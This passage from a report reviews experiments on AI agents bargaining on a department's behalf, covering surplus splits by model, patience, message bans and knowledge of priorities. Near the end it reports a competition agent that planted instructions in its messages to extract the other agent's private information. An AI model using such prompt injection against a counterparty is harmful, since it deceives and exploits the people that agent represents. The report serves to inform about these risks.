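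The averages may hide some unfairness. If the scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, a Haiku agent that sold too cheaply and paid too much would get low ratings for some deals and high ratings for others, and these would cancel out.

The employees also ranked their results from the four markets, which is a more direct test. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to agree for a significant result. The experiment therefore shows that any preference for the stronger agent's results was not overwhelming, but it doesn't show whether people would notice a larger loss.

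A department that used an agent might not find the problem in its records either. In simulations in *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), persuasive agents changed the choices of other agents across a network, but the agents acknowledged a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of their messages.

### A supply contract between nine models

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in a more controlled setting, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and if they have not agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

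When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which leaves an expected surplus of about $2,160 for the two sides to share. If the buyer pays $3,480 for them, each side can expect about $1,080. If it pays $4,000, the seller gets $1,600 and the buyer can expect about $560. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is about $960.

In the main tests, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The more capable models created more value and made fewer agreements that would lose money for one side.

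| Models | Share of possible surplus achieved | Loss-making agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest from each company | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 91.0% | 19.2% |

All the agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money. Most failures to do so came from two older models that do not reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini lost money in 36% of its negotiations, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is also in the weakest group but can reason, lost money in 2.9%. In about four out of five loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking each side's profit. The department can run the same check on its own share, as it can with a proposed division.

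### Who gets the larger share

Capability also affected the split when both models came from the same company. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini got 42% of the surplus from a copy of itself but only 35% from GPT-5.2. As a seller, it kept 58% against its copy and 48% against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 made an average of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 got better prices partly by holding out longer.

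This agrees with Project Deal, where both models also came from one company. The pattern was less simple when the models came from different companies. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus when the strongest models from the three companies bargained with each other and with copies of themselves.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
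| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got the largest share of the surplus of any buyer against every seller, but the smallest share of any seller against every buyer, so a single ranking of bargaining skill can't describe the results. Gemini-3-Pro did better than GPT-5.2 whichever of them was selling. Gemini often opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to add a modest margin to its costs and wait for the buyer to move.

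Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts who gets the larger share better than its capability does. But all the matches between companies used each company's strongest model, so none paired a weak model from one company with a strong model from another. The results show that similarly advanced models can bargain very differently. The department would need to know whether a weak agent from the right company could bargain on even terms with a much stronger one, and these matches did not test that.

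The cost of delay also made a large difference. Each agent was told that its profit would shrink by a fixed proportion every round. A $1,000 profit agreed in the third round would count as $810 for a patient agent that keeps 90% each time, but only $160 for an impatient one that keeps 40%. Buyers got 71% of the surplus on average when they were patient and the sellers were impatient, and 40% in the opposite case.

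Bargaining theory predicts 91% and 13% for these two cases, so the models stayed much closer to an even split than fully strategic players would. An impatient department might welcome that tendency, but it isn't guaranteed.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, patience, model strength, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. The department can tell its agent to act patiently whatever its real deadline, but the bluff might fail against an AI system that has seen the department's calendar. In the experiment, each agent had the other's stated patience and no reason to doubt it.

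### Taking away the words

Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment without messages, and the differences between companies remained. Persuasive language therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the stronger agents' success, and allowing only numerical offers may not fully protect the department.

Under the ban, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the agents achieved 92.8% of the possible surplus instead of 95.4%. The ban also changed how some models split the surplus. When GPT-5-mini bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%, while two of Google's models shifted in the seller's favour. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change. A numbers-only rule therefore does not reliably help the weaker side, and it could hurt a department whose role, buyer or seller, gets a smaller share under the rule.

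### Knowing what the other side wants

An AI system that cuts the month can profit from knowing the department's values, but language models seem to be much worse at using such knowledge in conversation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights for these terms. In some tests, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

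The table shows how well each side did, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible contract) to 1 (the best).

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. With 100 trials in each row, the seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the buyer's gain probably is not. By the middle of a negotiation, the informed agents had identified the other side's main priorities with over 70% accuracy, and they used this knowledge to please the other side. Sellers gave up their preferred model or interior without getting a noticeably higher price. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about money.

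Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring each agent, before every offer, to state what it would give and what it wanted in exchange. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. They also compared the agreements with the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The agreements were far from that division even when both agents knew each other's priorities.

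The main tests used one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which Liang and Xu found to be unusually soft sellers. Some of the sellers' generosity may therefore be particular to Qwen, although Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models including the newer Claude Opus 4.7, 12 did better as sellers than as buyers. So it seems unwise to choose a role expecting AI agents to always favour it.

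The department should not count on an opponent failing to use what it knows. Finding the best way to divide a month takes only a short calculation, which an agent that can run code could do before the conversation starts.

### Bargaining from a weak position

A side can also be weak because it is in a hurry or has no good alternative. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied this with the sale of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. When people bargained, the median price was $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Four small OpenAI models, each playing both sides, settled lower. Two of them had a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus.

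Shah and colleagues then gave one or both sides a better or worse alternative and more or less time. These changes mostly didn't affect the models' behavior. When details of the house were included, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in both cases. Several models also revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

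This appears to conflict with Liang and Xu, whose agents did respond to impatience. The difference may be because Liang and Xu mostly used newer and larger models, or because they gave the cost of delay as a number in a profit formula, which is easier to act on than a general description of time pressure. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not bargain better, but they compared only small models, and each model bargained against a copy of itself. The within-company results from Liang and Xu and from Project Deal are better evidence on that point.

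If a department has a good alternative, such as a second supercomputer centre, the practical risk is that its own agent will fail to use it. The department can at least itself work out what that alternative is worth and refuse any worse offer.

### Newer agents, better instructions and people

Anthropic repeated its market in a more controlled form in September 2026, with employees in six offices trading books. *Project Swap* (2026) reports that the agents traded well but often did not know enough about what their users liked. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

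Instructions may still matter when people put more work into them than the employees in Project Deal, who only gave their agents a few remarks about style. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, agents told to be tough did slightly better in the book market, while some cooperative agents knowingly took a less desirable book so that everyone would get one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, describes a competition in which entrants wrote and refined instructions for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Established principles of human negotiation still made a difference, and Shah and colleagues note that agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often.

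One agent in the competition tried to make the other reveal private information by planting instructions in the messages it sent. A more capable AI system could probably do this better, and the department would then lose its bargaining position even if all its offers were good.

Sending a person instead of an agent might not help. *PieArena* (2026) compares language agents with people in business-school negotiation exercises, using 167 sessions between people and more than 25,000 negotiations by agents. The agents performed as well as MBA students, and a post by the team that built them, *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, says they did better than trained students. People do seem to ask for more, though. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a bargaining experiment in which groups of people and groups of models produced similar total gains, but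 the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.
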